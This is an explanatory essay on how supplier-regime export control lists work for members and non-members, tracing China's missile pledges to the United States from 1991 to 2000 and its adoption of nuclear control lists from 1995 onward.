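# Following Supplier-Regime Control Lists Without Membership: China's Export Rules and the Prospect for AI Controls

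## How supplier regimes work and what a non-member can adopt

Export controls are laws that require a company to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technology abroad. Many of these items are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. Since the 1970s the main exporting countries have coordinated these laws through supplier regimes, which are informal groups rather than treaties. The members of a regime agree on a control list of items that need an export licence, and on guidelines for approving or refusing those exports. Each government then applies the list and guidelines through its own law.

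A state can follow these rules without joining the regimes. China is the most prominent example. Between 1997 and 2002, it wrote much of the regimes' lists into Chinese law while still a non-member. It joined the nuclear regime in 2004 and applied to the other three. Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, wrote in June 2026 that those applications stalled over members' concerns about China's proliferation record, and that China's interest then declined. How much a non-member has taken on depends on which parts of a regime any state can copy and which exist only among members.

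### Why exporting states coordinate

A government that refuses a sale on its own may only lose the sale, because the buyer can turn to a foreign competitor. If the other suppliers also refuse, the buyer has fewer alternatives, and no exporter has to suspect that its rivals are profiting from its restraint.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) began with meetings in London in 1975, a year after India's first nuclear test showed that technology supplied for peaceful purposes could be used to make a weapon. It has 48 members and covers nuclear material, reactors and related dual-use equipment. The Australia Group, which dates from 1985, deals with chemical and biological weapons. *The multilateral export control regimes*, by Brockmann and Héau, traces the group to a UN investigation of the Iran–Iraq War, which found that the makers of the chemical weapons used in the war had bought precursors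 and equipment from several Western states.

The G7 countries formed the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987 to limit the spread of missiles able to carry nuclear weapons. Its 35 members now control missiles and drones that could deliver any weapon of mass destruction, along with their parts. The Wassenaar Arrangement, the newest of the four regimes, has covered conventional arms and a wide range of dual-use goods since 1996. It replaced COCOM, the committee through which Western states had restricted exports to the Soviet bloc, but it does not target a fixed group of countries.

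All four regimes decide by consensus, and their rules bind members politically but not legally. The MTCR states that it has "no regime-wide compliance or verification provisions", and members raise doubts about an export bilaterally. Members therefore face no inspections that a state could avoid by staying outside.

Non-members also have a practical reason to borrow a regime's list. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, obliges every state to maintain effective controls on materials related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery. A trade ministry that wrote its own list would need specialists in rocket propulsion, toxic chemistry and uranium enrichment, but the regimes publish lists that anyone can use. Many countries outside the Australia Group have used them, according to the chair's statement from the group's latest annual meeting (Australia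 Group, 2026).

### One export through a licensing system

When a foreign engineering institute orders a vibration test bench, the company selling it first compares the bench with the control list. Both car makers and missile makers need these machines, which shake a component to find out whether it will survive in use. Test equipment is Item 15 of the MTCR's list, called the Annex, but the item does not cover every vibration test bench. According to the MTCR's *Annex Handbook* (2017), which the US government compiles, whether a product needs a licence depends on its technical specifications.

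If the bench meets the listed specification, the company applies to its national licensing office. No regime takes part in the decision. The application normally includes an end-user certificate, a signed statement from the buyer about the item's use. For nuclear-related goods, an earlier version of the NSG's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* calls for a statement of the uses and the locations of use, and for an assurance that the item will not be used in a nuclear explosive or in a nuclear fuel cycle that lacks international safeguards. If an item could contribute to a delivery system for weapons of mass destruction, the MTCR's guidelines require the recipient's government, not only the buyer, to promise that the item will serve only the stated purpose and that nobody will modify, copy or re-export it without the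 exporting government's consent.

Officials next review the application. The MTCR's guidelines give them six factors:

- concerns about the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction;
- the capabilities and aims of the recipient state's missile and space programmes;
- the significance of the item for developing a delivery system;
- the likely end use, including the value of the recipient's assurances;
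- any relevant multilateral agreements;
- the risk that the item reaches terrorists.

The outcome also depends on which of the Annex's two categories the item belongs to. Category I covers complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg over at least 300 km, along with their major subsystems. The guidelines set a strong presumption of denial for these items, whatever the purpose of the sale, and prohibit any export of the factories that make them. Reviewers must also account for the trade-off between range and payload, since a rocket rated below 500 kg may be able to carry that much over a shorter distance. The test bench belongs to Category II, where governments decide case by case, but the strong presumption of denial also applies there if they judge that the buyer intends to use the item to deliver weapons of mass destruction.

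Once the company has a licence, it presents its papers at customs, where officers can stop a shipment if its contents, quantity or destination differ from what the licensing office approved. Under the MTCR's rules, the approval also covers the minimum technology that the same buyer needs to install, operate, maintain and repair the bench. Further design or production know-how needs a separate review.

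Suppose instead that the bench falls just below the listed specification, and that the institute works for a missile programme. Under the list alone, the sale would not need a licence. A catch-all clause requires a licence for an unlisted item when the exporter knows or should know of a forbidden end use. The MTCR's own clause is somewhat less strict. The exporter needs a licence if the authorities have told it that the item may be meant for a delivery system. If the exporter learns this by itself, it must notify the authorities, who decide whether to require a licence. The MTCR began requiring members to have catch-all controls in 2003, and the NSG did the same in 2004.

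A narrow control list can miss goods used to make the items it covers. In the early 1990s, evidence emerged that a party to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had sought unlisted dual-use items to build listed equipment. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) responded in 1992 with a second list, for dual-use goods. The NSG recounts this history in *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Kazakhstan* (2019), which the International Atomic Energy Agency circulated on its behalf.

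### What an outsider can copy

Almost everything in the walk-through above rests on published text. What happens between governments is harder to reproduce from outside.

| Part of a regime | Can an outsider take it over alone? |
|---|---|
| Control list | Yes |
| Guidelines for approving or refusing exports | Yes |
| Catch-all clause | Yes, through national law |
| Exchange of refusals | No |
| Rule against undercutting another member's refusal | No |
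| Shared intelligence and discussion of cases | Only if a member chooses to share |
| A vote on changes to the list and guidelines | No |

A state can adopt a regime's control list without its guidelines, or the guidelines without the list. The list determines which exports a licensing officer reviews, and the guidelines guide the decision on whether to approve them. Two countries with identical lists may therefore reach opposite decisions on the same order for missile parts, and comparing only their laws would not reveal the difference. Even members can decide differently, because each government applies the guidelines at its own discretion.

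The exchange of refusals is the most useful part of the regimes that is closed to non-members. When an NSG member refuses a dual-use export, it notifies the others, which have agreed not to approve such a transfer without first consulting the government that refused. The MTCR has a similar "no-undercut" policy. The Australia Group's *Membership* criteria require a candidate to set up a system for notifying refusals and to keep the information it receives confidential. Brockmann and Héau add that regime members exchange information on attempted illicit purchases and, in some cases, on licences they have granted.

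A non-member has no right to receive any of this. If a member turns down the engineering institute's order because of what its intelligence service knows, the institute can place the same order with a company in a non-member state. Officials there may apply the same list and the same six factors in good faith and still approve the sale, because nobody has told them about the refusal. Copying the rules does not give them that information. The MTCR's guidelines allow members to exchange relevant information with "other governments applying the same Guidelines", but only "as necessary and appropriate", which leaves the decision with the government that holds the information.

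These closed parts are stronger in some regimes than in others. According to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group, Wassenaar members exchange information on arms deliveries and other exports but cannot veto one another's sales the way COCOM members could. A state outside Wassenaar therefore mainly misses out on information, rather than on a binding way to restrain its competitors' sales.

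The vote matters because control lists change as technology does. A new entry needs every member's consent, so any member can block one. SIPRI reports that Russia, which belongs to every regime except the Australia Group, has vetoed additions. Non-members can neither propose nor block entries. The NSG acknowledges in its 2019 self-description that non-members have complained about requirements set without their participation. It replies that it publishes its decisions and that confidential meetings allow the frank discussion that consensus depends on.

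### Member, declared adherent, list copier

A state can be a member of a regime, a declared adherent, or an undeclared copier of its control list. A member has been admitted with the agreement of every existing member and takes part in both the open and the closed parts of the regime. When the MTCR's members assess a candidate, they consider whether it has a legally based and effective system of export control and whether it enforces that system. A declared adherent is an outsider that has formally told the regime it will follow the guidelines and the list. List copying means writing the list, or much of it, into national law, with or without such a declaration. An undeclared copier has no obligation to the regime, so it may leave out entries, add its own, or let its version go out of date.

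The MTCR made this distinction in its *Public Statement from the Plenary Meeting of the Missile Technology Control Regime* (2014). Members encouraged non-members to apply the list and guidelines "to any extent" and to report that they had done so. Separately, they invited countries to declare full adherence, a political commitment to control every item on the Annex according to the guidelines, "including any subsequent changes". Committing to subsequent changes is the hard part for a government, because it means accepting in advance rules that others will write.

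Roald Næss, the Norwegian ambassador who then chaired the MTCR, told an export control seminar in Tokyo that adherence is unilateral, needs no acceptance by the regime and is unrelated to membership (Næss 2015, *Statement by the MTCR Chair*). It takes effect as soon as the French foreign ministry, the regime's point of contact, receives the notice. By 2019 the requirements had grown slightly. *Ringing the changes*, in the trade journal WorldECR, quotes wording from that year's meeting under which states were invited to promise to follow the Annex and guidelines and also to notify the regime that they had established controls consistent with them.

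Few governments have taken up the offer. The MTCR's *Membership* page lists four adherents: Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia. All four are full members of the NSG, so a state can belong to one regime without belonging to another. Brockmann and Héau mention that adherents get some access in return, including invitations to technical meetings, briefings on list changes, meetings with the chair and some of the presentations that licensing and enforcement experts give to members. This helps a licensing office keep its list current, but it is much less than taking part in the exchange of refusals.

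Some countries have made older or looser commitments to the MTCR. *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, counts Israel, Macedonia, Romania and Slovakia as having adhered "on a less formal basis" and describes China as having agreed to apply the guidelines. None of these countries is on the regime's own list of adherents. A country that is said to "follow the MTCR" may therefore have sent a formal notice to Paris, made a promise to another government or included a passage in its national law.

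To adhere to the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) guidelines, a government writes to the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency that it will act in accordance with them, in a letter intended for publication, according to the group's *Adherence* page. The declaration brings "no rights or privileges", and the group and its members have no active role in verifying it. Israel, India, Pakistan, Namibia, Jordan and the United Arab Emirates are listed as adherents. According to the NSG's *How can a government adhere to the NSG Guidelines?*, the group's chair has a mandate to keep adherents informed of changes to the guidelines and lists.

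In the NSG, unlike in the MTCR, a declaration of adherence bears on membership, because prior adherence is one of the factors in judging an application. On its web page, the NSG words this almost as a precondition (a candidate "must have previously adhered"), but in its 2019 self-description it promises only to take earlier adherence into account. A declaration does not entitle a state to admission under either version. Adhering may also bring a modest benefit to a state as a buyer. Under the earlier version of the dual-use guidelines, suppliers are to obtain assurances about re-export before they sell to "a country not adhering to the Guidelines". This wording does not cover countries that have adhered.

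The Australia Group's adherence process resembles the MTCR's. A government notifies the chair, and the members do not decide whether to accept, according to the World Trade Organization handbook *International export regulations and controls*. Kazakhstan declared its adherence in 2015, and no other state did so until Albania and Montenegro in 2025. Brockmann and Héau caution against treating the small number of adherents as a measure of the list's reach. Many states, for example, adopt the European Union's list, which incorporates the regimes' lists, without formally declaring adherence to any regime.

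The Wassenaar Arrangement appears to have no procedure for non-members to declare adherence. Its *Outreach* page offers 45 partner countries briefings on its annual meeting and on list changes, and a country that wants to take part registers its interest with the chair or the secretariat, but the page sets out no way to declare adherence. In Wassenaar documents, "prospective adherents" are candidates for membership. Copying the lists can still help a state gain admission, because one factor, according to the WTO handbook, is whether the state has used them as a reference for its national controls. A non-member can align its own law with Wassenaar and announce that it has done so, but this gives it no formal status.

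The same question arises for AI. The United States and some of its partners now control advanced chips and chip-making equipment through national rules that go beyond the four regimes' lists. A rival state with its own chips to sell would have to decide whether to follow such rules, or those of a future allied AI consortium, even though it had no vote on them.

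## China's missile promises to the United States, 1991 to 2000

China promised the United States three times between 1991 and 2000 that it would restrain its missile exports, but in that period it published no list of the missile goods that needed a licence. US officials had to work out what each promise covered from a few sentences of diplomatic text, which the two governments usually interpreted differently.

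The arguments began in 1988 over China's sale to Saudi Arabia of DF-3 missiles, which have a range of at least 2,500 km. *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (Medeiros 2002) reconstructs the talks that followed, using documents and interviews with officials on both sides. In September 1988 the US defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, obtained a private assurance that China would sell no more intermediate-range missiles to the Middle East, but he did not find out what range China meant by "intermediate". He also told the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping that Washington was ready to license American-made satellites for launch on Chinese rockets. Each launch earned China $15 million to $30 million, and US officials hoped this income would replace income from missile sales. Over the next twelve years Washington repeatedly granted and withheld permission for these launches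 to influence China's missile exports.

### The pledge of November 1991 and the letter of 1992

By this time Chinese aerospace companies were marketing two new missiles abroad, the M-9, with a range of 600 km, and the shorter-range M-11. In early 1991 US intelligence sighted launch vehicles for the M-11 in Pakistan. That June President George H. W. Bush's administration imposed sanctions on two Chinese companies, one that marketed missiles and one that launched satellites. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1996), the sanctions stopped exports of missile technology, high-speed computers and satellites for launch in China.

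Until then China had publicly rejected any duty to follow the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). In March 1991 its foreign minister, Qian Qichen, said that China had not attended the members' meeting in Tokyo and so should not be bound by obligations other countries had agreed among themselves. But in private, Chinese officials had been telling American visitors since December 1989 that they would respect the regime's guidelines.

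China's public position changed in November 1991, when Secretary of State James Baker became the most senior US official to visit Beijing openly since the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989. Baker announced at a press conference, with no Chinese official beside him, that China intended to observe the MTCR's "guidelines and parameters", and that the United States understood this to include the M-9 and M-11 missiles. The Chinese foreign ministry said that China "may consider observing" them "in actual transfers". Four days later, the ministry said that China "intends to abide" by the regime.

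Washington wanted the commitment in writing, and Qian sent Baker a letter on 1 February 1992, the day after Bush met Premier Li Peng at the United Nations. Neither government published the letter. On 22 February the Chinese foreign ministry said that, once the United States had "effectively" lifted the sanctions, China would act in accordance with the guidelines and parameters in its exports of "missiles and missile technology". Washington waived the sanctions on 23 March.

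The sanctions gave Baker something to trade, and Medeiros thinks they played a critical part. But Deng and Qian also had domestic reasons to settle. They were arguing against conservatives who wanted to confront the West, and an agreement with the United States helped them show that their approach worked.

Baker's account of the pledge weakened over time. He told Congress in 1992 that China had specifically agreed to apply the guidelines to both the M-9 and the M-11. In his memoirs he wrote that Qian had refused the words "will observe" and insisted on "intends to observe", which seemed to allow for cheating somewhere in the Chinese defence industry. In 1998 he told Medeiros that the pledge clearly covered the M-9 but probably not the M-11.

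### Range, payload and the M-11

Wolfsthal's *U.S. and Chinese Views on Proliferation* (1994) traces the MTCR's 300 km range parameter to the Soviet Scud-B, the most widely exported ballistic missile in history. It traces the 500 kg payload parameter to an intelligence estimate that a country's first nuclear weapon would weigh at least that much.

China advertised the M-11 as carrying 800 kg over 290 km (Wolfsthal gives 280 km). It argued that the missile was outside the MTCR because its stated range was below 300 km, regardless of the warhead's weight. In May 1991, Chinese leaders told a US envoy that they had sold Pakistan some "short-range tactical missiles" and that all of them were below the MTCR's limits. The United States replied that the test is how far a missile can fly with a 500 kg warhead, and that the M-11 would fly farther than 300 km with that lighter load.

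The physics supports the American reading. A missile with a lighter warhead is moving faster when its motor stops, because the same amount of propellant accelerates less mass. Leaving aside air resistance and other losses, the range of a short-range missile grows with the square of that speed, so increasing the range from 290 km to 300 km requires only about 1.7% more speed.

A missile's final speed is proportional to the natural logarithm of the ratio between its launch mass and its mass after the propellant has burned. Suppose a missile weighs 4,000 kg at launch, including 2,400 kg of propellant and an 800 kg warhead. The ratio is 4,000 to 1,600, or 2.5, and its logarithm is about 0.92. With a 500 kg warhead, the ratio is 3,700 to 1,300, or 2.85, and the logarithm is about 1.05. The missile ends up about 14% faster and flies about 30% farther, or nearly 380 km instead of 290 km. These figures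 are invented, not the M-11's, but they show how far a missile so close to the limit could exceed it with a lighter warhead. Under China's reading, a manufacturer could keep a missile outside the regime by quoting its range with a heavy warhead.

Wolfsthal points out that China knew how Washington interpreted the 1991 pledge and did not correct that interpretation before Washington lifted the sanctions. Gordon Oehler, a former head of the CIA's Nonproliferation Center, told the Senate in 1998 that China delivered 34 M-11s to Pakistan in November 1992. China denied the delivery. In August 1993 the new Clinton administration sanctioned eleven Chinese entities, but only for supplying M-11 equipment. The State Department considered the evidence that China had supplied complete missiles insufficient, although the CIA disagreed.

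For years, the United States did not decide whether China had sent Pakistan complete missiles, a finding that would have required heavier sanctions. Kan (2002), in *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*, reports two explanations for the delay. Some people said the missiles had never left their crates at a Pakistani air base. Critics in Congress accused the administration of setting its standard of proof so high that it would never have to decide.

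### The link to arms sales to Taiwan

Two months before the reported delivery, Bush had approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan for $5.8 billion. China called this a breach of the August 1982 joint communiqué. The United States had said in that document that its arms sales to Taiwan would not exceed recent levels in quality or quantity, and that it intended to reduce them gradually.

After the sale, Chinese negotiators began to answer complaints about missiles with complaints about Taiwan. They seldom made this argument in print, but Medeiros heard three versions of it in interviews with Chinese and American officials. The first was that China would respect American security concerns when the United States respected China's. The second was that if Washington could interpret the 1982 communiqué loosely, China could interpret its MTCR pledge just as loosely. The third, made especially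 by military officials, was that China armed Pakistan to balance India, as the United States armed Taiwan to balance the mainland.

It is less certain that China sent the M-11s in retaliation. Medeiros thinks this likely because China seemed to have left its contract with Pakistan dormant for most of 1992. Wolfsthal considers it possible. However, the Congressional Research Service cites reports that China had delivered M-11 guidance units before Washington waived the first sanctions. It also cites a report that Pakistan paid $83 million in late 1992 under a 1988 contract. The F-16 sale may therefore have determined when China delivered missiles that Pakistan had ordered long before.

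### The joint statement of October 1994

China responded to the 1993 sanctions by putting its earlier promise in doubt. Liu Huaqiu, a senior Chinese diplomat, said that China had made the promise in exchange for the removal of the 1991 sanctions. He said that because the United States had resumed them, China had no alternative but to "reconsider its commitment to the MTCR".

Within weeks Washington offered to waive the new sanctions in return for a firmer promise. US satellite makers were also lobbying for relief because the sanctions threatened their launch contracts. Satellites are not on the MTCR's control list, but some of their components are. In December 1993 the administration approved the sale of a supercomputer to China and exempted commercial communications satellites from missile sanctions, which allowed two to be exported. China agreed in January to resume talks, but they made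 little progress until June 1994, when President Clinton stopped making China's trade status depend on human rights. Wolfsthal saw no noticeable effect on China from the looser satellite rules. The sequence suggests that the satellite exemption helped restart the talks but was not enough to produce an agreement.

On 4 October 1994 Qian and Secretary of State Warren Christopher signed a joint statement in which China promised not to export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of delivering 500 kg or more over a distance of 300 km or more. The two governments agreed that a missile met this definition if it had enough energy to do so, whatever combination of range and payload its maker had demonstrated or advertised. The United States waived the 1993 sanctions on 1 November.

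China's promise to ban exports of complete missiles went further than the MTCR requires, since the regime's members apply only a strong presumption of denial. But the promise did not mention missile technology, over which Washington had imposed sanctions in 1991 and 1993.

In principle, the definition removed China's argument about the M-11. The Congressional Research Service took it to mean that both governments now officially regarded the missile as covered. Wolfsthal was more cautious, because Qian and his aides never mentioned the M-11 or admitted that it met the definition.

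### Guidelines without the annex

In 1995, according to press reports, the CIA found that China had recently delivered missile parts to Pakistan. Chinese companies were also reported to be helping Pakistan build a missile factory at Rawalpindi. When US officials raised such exports with Liu in Washington that year, the Chinese side said for the first time that its adherence to the "guidelines and parameters" did not include the MTCR's annex, the regime's control list. It added that China had never accepted the 1993 revision of the guidelines, which extended them to missiles of any size intended for weapons of mass destruction.

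Guidelines do very little to control components without a list specifying which gyroscopes, machine tools or propellant chemicals need a licence. China's claim was also hard to reconcile with its February 1992 statement, which applied the guidelines to exports of "missile technology". The State Department (2005) described the annex as an "integral" list to which the guidelines apply.

The American position had earlier been less clear. Kan found that the State Department described China's commitment in 1996 as consistent with both the guidelines and the annex. But according to a Senate committee report in 2000, the department had argued to Congress that China had accepted only the guidelines. If China had published a list, both governments could have checked which items it covered, but Chinese officials said they controlled missile technology through internal regulations, which outsiders could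 not examine.

### Talks on membership, 1997–98

China made its next concessions around two presidential summits. In September 1997 Qian privately promised Secretary of State Madeleine Albright that China would stop selling C-801 and C-802 anti-ship cruise missiles to Iran. The MTCR did not cover these short-range missiles, so China went further than the regime's list required. China had delivered about 150 of the 400 missiles Iran had ordered. Clinton in turn privately assured President Jiang Zemin that the United States did not support independence for Taiwan, two Chinas, or Taiwan's membership in organisations that require statehood.

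In early 1998 US officials drafted a larger bargain. Washington would support China's membership of the MTCR, allow more satellite launches and issue a blanket waiver of the Tiananmen sanctions for future commercial launches. In exchange, China would have to:

- establish effective controls on MTCR items, and catch-all controls on goods for missile programmes of that class;
- stop supplying controlled goods to such programmes in countries outside the regime, including Pakistan and Iran;
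- end all help for Iran's ground-to-ground missiles.

John Holum, an American under secretary of state, brought the offer to Beijing in April, and China rejected it. Medeiros argues that Washington was offering money to settle what had become a political dispute about Taiwan. By then, Bush and Clinton had granted 20 waivers for satellite launches, according to Yuan's *Assessing Chinese Nonproliferation Policy* (2002). Yuan concludes that the launches had some influence on China but could not outweigh its security interests.

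At the June 1998 summit, China agreed to "actively study" joining the Missile Technology Control Regime. Medeiros takes this to mean that China would open a formal debate among its ministries. In November, China gave the United States a detailed list of questions about membership. Some foreign ministry officials thought joining was inevitable but wanted more concessions first, while the armed forces and the aerospace industry firmly opposed it.

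Both sides also pledged at the summit to prevent exports that could "in any way assist" nuclear-capable ballistic missiles in India or Pakistan. Medeiros reads this pledge as finally covering annex items for those two countries. Clinton then repeated his assurances on Taiwan in public while in China. They also discussed a trade in which Washington would not sell Taiwan long-range missile defences and China would end missile cooperation with Iran. The proposal failed because China wanted a ban on all missile defence cooperation with Taiwan.

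Analysts disagreed about how much China's absence from the regime's creation mattered. Yanping Chen argued in 1994 that it was the source of the trouble, and that the quarrels over definitions would not have arisen if China had taken part. Wolfsthal replied that several states with no part in writing the rules followed them fully. In his view, China worried less about missiles than about advanced combat aircraft, which the MTCR does not cover. China's behaviour fits Wolfsthal's explanation better, since China accepted the regime's definition of a missile in 1994 and still kept exporting missile parts. Even so, Chinese officials kept citing their exclusion as a reason not to join.

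### "MTCR adherent" in US law

US law offered China a possible benefit from a more formal commitment. The penalties are in section 2797b of Title 22, the U.S. Code's *Transfers of missile equipment or technology by foreign persons*. The president must impose sanctions on a foreign company that knowingly trades in MTCR items contributing to missiles in a country that is not an "MTCR adherent". Their severity depends on the item:

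| What the company supplied | Minimum US penalty |
|---|---|
| A Category II item, such as a component | For two years, no US government contracts for missile equipment or technology, and no licences to receive it |
| A Category I item, such as a complete missile | For at least two years, no US government contracts at all, and no licences for anything on the US Munitions List |
| Any such item, if it contributed substantially to a missile programme | In addition, no imports of the company's products into the United States for at least two years |

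These sanctions do not apply to an export authorised under the laws of an MTCR adherent, unless the exporter obtained the authorisation by fraud. They also do not apply if the adherent is prosecuting the company, although since 1999 the president has had to certify that the prosecution is comprehensive and satisfactory. If China had been an adherent in the 1990s, the United States would have deferred to approvals given under unpublished rules. The president can also waive sanctions on national security grounds, which is how Chinese companies obtained relief.

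Section 2797c of the U.S. Code defines an MTCR adherent as either a participant in the regime or a country that controls MTCR items by the regime's standards under an "international understanding" with the United States. This differs from the regime's own category of declared adherent, which a state can enter by sending a notice.

In November 1999 Congress narrowed that phrase for any understanding concluded after 1 January 2000. The country must now either specifically agree not to make the exports that US law would penalise, or specifically accept that the United States keeps the right to impose sanctions for them. A country that chooses the first option avoids sanctions only by giving up the exports that would incur them. The second option makes it an adherent in name but leaves its firms open to sanctions. A government that wanted to keep supplying Pakistan would have gained almost nothing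 from either.

Congress also made it politically awkward to recognize a country as an adherent. When a US action gives a country that status, the president must send Congress the text of any agreement. Since 1999, the head of US intelligence has also had to report any credible information that the country engaged in sanctionable trade in the previous two years.

The United States appears never to have treated China as an adherent. The Congressional Research Service wrote in 1996 that China had made a unilateral pledge in the 1994 statement but was "still not considered" an adherent for the purposes of US law. *Missile Technology* (2001), a chapter of a US Commerce Department report, names Israel, Romania and South Korea, but not China, as examples of countries that had announced unilateral adherence to the guidelines.

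### The pledge of November 2000 and the sanctions of 2001

US–China relations worsened in 1999, after NATO accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and a congressional committee accused China of stealing nuclear secrets. In February 2000 the United States stopped processing applications to launch satellites on Chinese rockets. It was also heading towards sanctions over China's pattern of missile transfers to Pakistan and Iran. A State Department official said the pattern was becoming intolerable.

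On 21 November 2000 the Chinese foreign ministry made a new promise. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Analysis of Missile Control Agreement between China and the U.S*, written the following week, called it China's most explicit pledge to date. China said it had no intention of assisting "in any way" the development of ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, which it defined by the usual thresholds of a 500 kg payload and a 300 km range. It also promised to publish a "comprehensive" list of missile-related and dual-use items requiring export licences. For items not on the list, it would still exercise "special scrutiny and caution", a loose form of catch-all clause.

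According to Scoblic (2000), in *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions*, the State Department responded to China's announcement in less than an hour. It said that it would resume work on the satellite applications and waive sanctions on Chinese entities for past help to Pakistan and Iran. It did impose sanctions on the Pakistani and Iranian recipients. Pakistan was penalised for receiving complete missile systems, although Washington had never formally found that the Chinese seller had transferred any.

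China did not mention the MTCR in the statement, although it promised to "take into account the relevant practices of other countries". A Chinese embassy spokesman said that there was no "rush" to join a regime drawn up without China. The State Department called the promise "a much more comprehensive commitment" than China's earlier ones, but one of its officials told Scoblic that the test would be how China carried it out.

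China had promised the list "at an early date" but had not published it by 1 September 2001, when the United States imposed sanctions on the China Metallurgical Equipment Corporation for allegedly transferring missile components to Pakistan. The sanctions were to last at least two years and again blocked satellite exports to China. That October, Yuan told a US congressional commission that Beijing was increasingly tying its cooperation to American policy on Taiwan and missile defence. China published its regulations and list on 25 August 2002, while the two governments were preparing for Jiang's visit to President George W. Bush's ranch in Texas.

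## China's nuclear and chemical control lists, 1995 to 2004

China made three promises about missile exports before it published a missile control list, but it moved faster on nuclear trade. After an export worth about $70,000 was exposed, China wrote both of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's control lists into its law between September 1997 and June 1998. The group admitted China as a member in 2004.

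### The ring magnets

In the summer of 1995 a Chinese state-owned company sold ring magnets to a Pakistani institute involved in the country's nuclear weapons programme. In a speech to the US Senate, *Transfer of Nuclear Technology to Third Countries*, Thomas (1996) cited reports of more than 5,000 magnets. The magnets form part of the bearing that holds the rotor in place in a gas centrifuge, which enriches uranium by spinning it at very high speed. Ring magnets are also used in stereos and windscreen wipers. The Congressional Record's *Chinese Nuclear Exports to Pakistan* (1996) reprints the Washington Times article that exposed the sale on 5 February 1996.

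US law required sanctions if Secretary of State Warren Christopher determined that China had "willfully" exported nuclear weapons technology. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Pledge by China Averts U.S. Sanctions*, he found ample evidence of the magnet sale but no proof that senior officials in Beijing knew about it. China neither confirmed nor denied the sale. In May 1996, after four months of talks, China promised to sell no more such magnets to non-nuclear states and to give no help to nuclear facilities outside safeguards, the inspections and accounting by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The United States imposed no sanctions, and the agreement contained no means of enforcement.

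Chinese negotiators also argued that ring magnets were not on the "trigger list", the international list of nuclear goods that a country may export only under safeguards. Cupitt and Murayama (1999), in *Export Controls in the People's Republic of China 1998*, found that the list does not use the term. However, its entry on centrifuge bearings describes magnets that "may be ring-shaped", and the magnets sold to Pakistan may have met the specifications in that entry. China had no public list of nuclear equipment at the time, so its exporters had no such entry to check.

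China had avoided sanctions because its leaders apparently did not know about the sale. American officials pressed for new rules by arguing that if a state-owned company could sell centrifuge parts without the leaders' knowledge, China's controls were not working.

Under the existing system, the nuclear industry largely supervised itself. The China National Nuclear Corporation, which had a financial interest in the sales, approved its subsidiaries' exports with "ratification documents" rather than licences. *China's evolving nuclear export control regime* (Xu, 2019) recounts that the foreign ministry did not always hear about these exports. The main nuclear regulations, from 1987, covered materials such as enriched uranium and plutonium but not equipment. As with missiles, Chinese diplomats cited internal control lists but refused to show them to the Americans.

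*Chasing the Dragon* (Medeiros 2005) treats the magnet sale as the turning point. Chinese officials told Medeiros they had learned from the case that their internal controls were weak and that they needed rules based on international lists. The case probably sped up the drafting of those rules rather than starting it, since a Chinese source told Cupitt and Murayama that drafting had begun as early as late 1993. The May 1996 pledge may not have been enough on its own. WISE, an anti-nuclear group in Amsterdam, relayed a newspaper report that Washington had protested that August about another sale to Pakistan, of an industrial furnace and diagnostic equipment.

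### Copying the nuclear lists

A State Council circular of May 1997 made China's pledge an official instruction. It prohibited Chinese companies from supplying nuclear or related dual-use goods to facilities outside IAEA safeguards, or exchanging staff and technical data with them. The circular had a preliminary control list attached, based on that of the Zangger Committee, a group of suppliers that determines which exports require safeguards under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT).

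China's September 1997 regulations set up a public licensing system for nuclear materials and specialised nuclear equipment. Only companies designated by the State Council could export these goods. A company applied first to the China Atomic Energy Agency, which had 15 days to respond. Applications for nuclear materials then went to the defence industry commission, and those for equipment went to the trade ministry. If an export affected national security or foreign policy, officials could also consult the foreign ministry and the State Council, and this consultation had no deadline. The control list virtually matched the trigger list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG).

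In June 1998 China issued separate regulations for dual-use nuclear goods, with a list identical to the NSG's. The government had not monitored such exports well, and the regulations closed what Medeiros calls a major loophole. The trade ministry took the lead on these exports, and the atomic energy agency gave technical advice.

Medeiros adds that the 1998 rules included a catch-all clause, which the NSG did not then require. Officials could use it to stop the export of any item, listed or not, but the rules did not specify what would trigger it. Cupitt and Murayama did not count this as a catch-all control. A normal catch-all clause also puts a duty on the exporter. Xu lists a catch-all principle among China's 2006 and 2007 revisions to its nuclear rules.

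A more important difference was in the guidelines. NSG members required a recipient of their nuclear goods to accept "full-scope" safeguards, which cover all of a country's nuclear facilities. China required safeguards only on the goods it supplied and the facilities that used them. The difference mattered most for Pakistan, which had not signed the NPT and had facilities that the IAEA did not inspect. China's rules allowed a company to help build a power reactor there if the reactor was inspected, even while Pakistan made material for weapons elsewhere, but the NSG's guidelines did not.

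China joined the Zangger Committee in October 1997 but stayed out of the NSG. Cupitt and Murayama explain this partly by China's relations with Pakistan, which the NSG's requirement for full-scope safeguards would have strained. They also found that Chinese officials and scholars preferred rules based on treaties to those of informal supplier groups. The Zangger Committee fit that preference better than the NSG did because it interprets a treaty that China had already joined.

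Cupitt and Murayama measured how closely China's whole export control system matched international practice, using 72 questions worth one point each. China's score rose from 27.5 in 1996 to 41 in 1998, when it scored 2.5 out of 3 on control lists but only 5 out of 12 on adherence to the regimes. The scores don't measure how well China's system worked, but they show that China had copied the lists more fully than it had accepted the regimes.

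### The dormant agreement of 1985

The United States could reward China with better access to American nuclear technology, which the two countries' 1985 agreement on peaceful nuclear cooperation had promised. Congress had attached conditions to the agreement, and for more than twelve years no president was willing to certify that China had met them.

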